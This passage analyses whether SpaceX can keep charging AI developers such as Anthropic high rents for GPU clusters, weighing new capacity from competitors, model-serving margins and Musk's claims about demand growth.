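SpaceX can charge high rents only while large clusters available soon are scarce, and several companies are adding capacity. Microsoft's will arrive from late 2027, Google and Amazon are also building quickly, and SpaceX plans to add 10 GW. AI developers also have other suppliers. Anthropic reportedly has agreements with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out GPUs (杨, *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*).

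Rents could also fall if AI becomes cheaper. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI developers keep more than 60% of what they charge for running their models, and over 85% for one of Anthropic's, so competitors have plenty of room to cut prices. If the price of tokens halved and nothing else changed, a tenant would earn about $50 billion from a gigawatt and have nothing left after paying $50 billion in rent.

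When an analyst asked in August whether SpaceX could keep its premium pricing, Musk replied that prices should rise because demand is growing about ten times as fast as the output of memory chips. He said demand is growing 200% a year but gave no source. Memory output also probably understates the growth in the supply of AI computing. Nvidia forecasts 75% revenue growth, which suggests that supply will grow much faster than memory output, though still more slowly than the demand Musk describes.

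So far the market has moved in SpaceX's favor. Johnsen said in August that the economics had become "increasingly favorable" with each agreement, and Anthropic has since committed to more than twice its original monthly payment. That makes high rents plausible for the first buildings of 2027. They are less certain for buildings that open in December, because SpaceX will still be recovering the cost of those in 2028 and 2029, when customers will have far more capacity to choose from.
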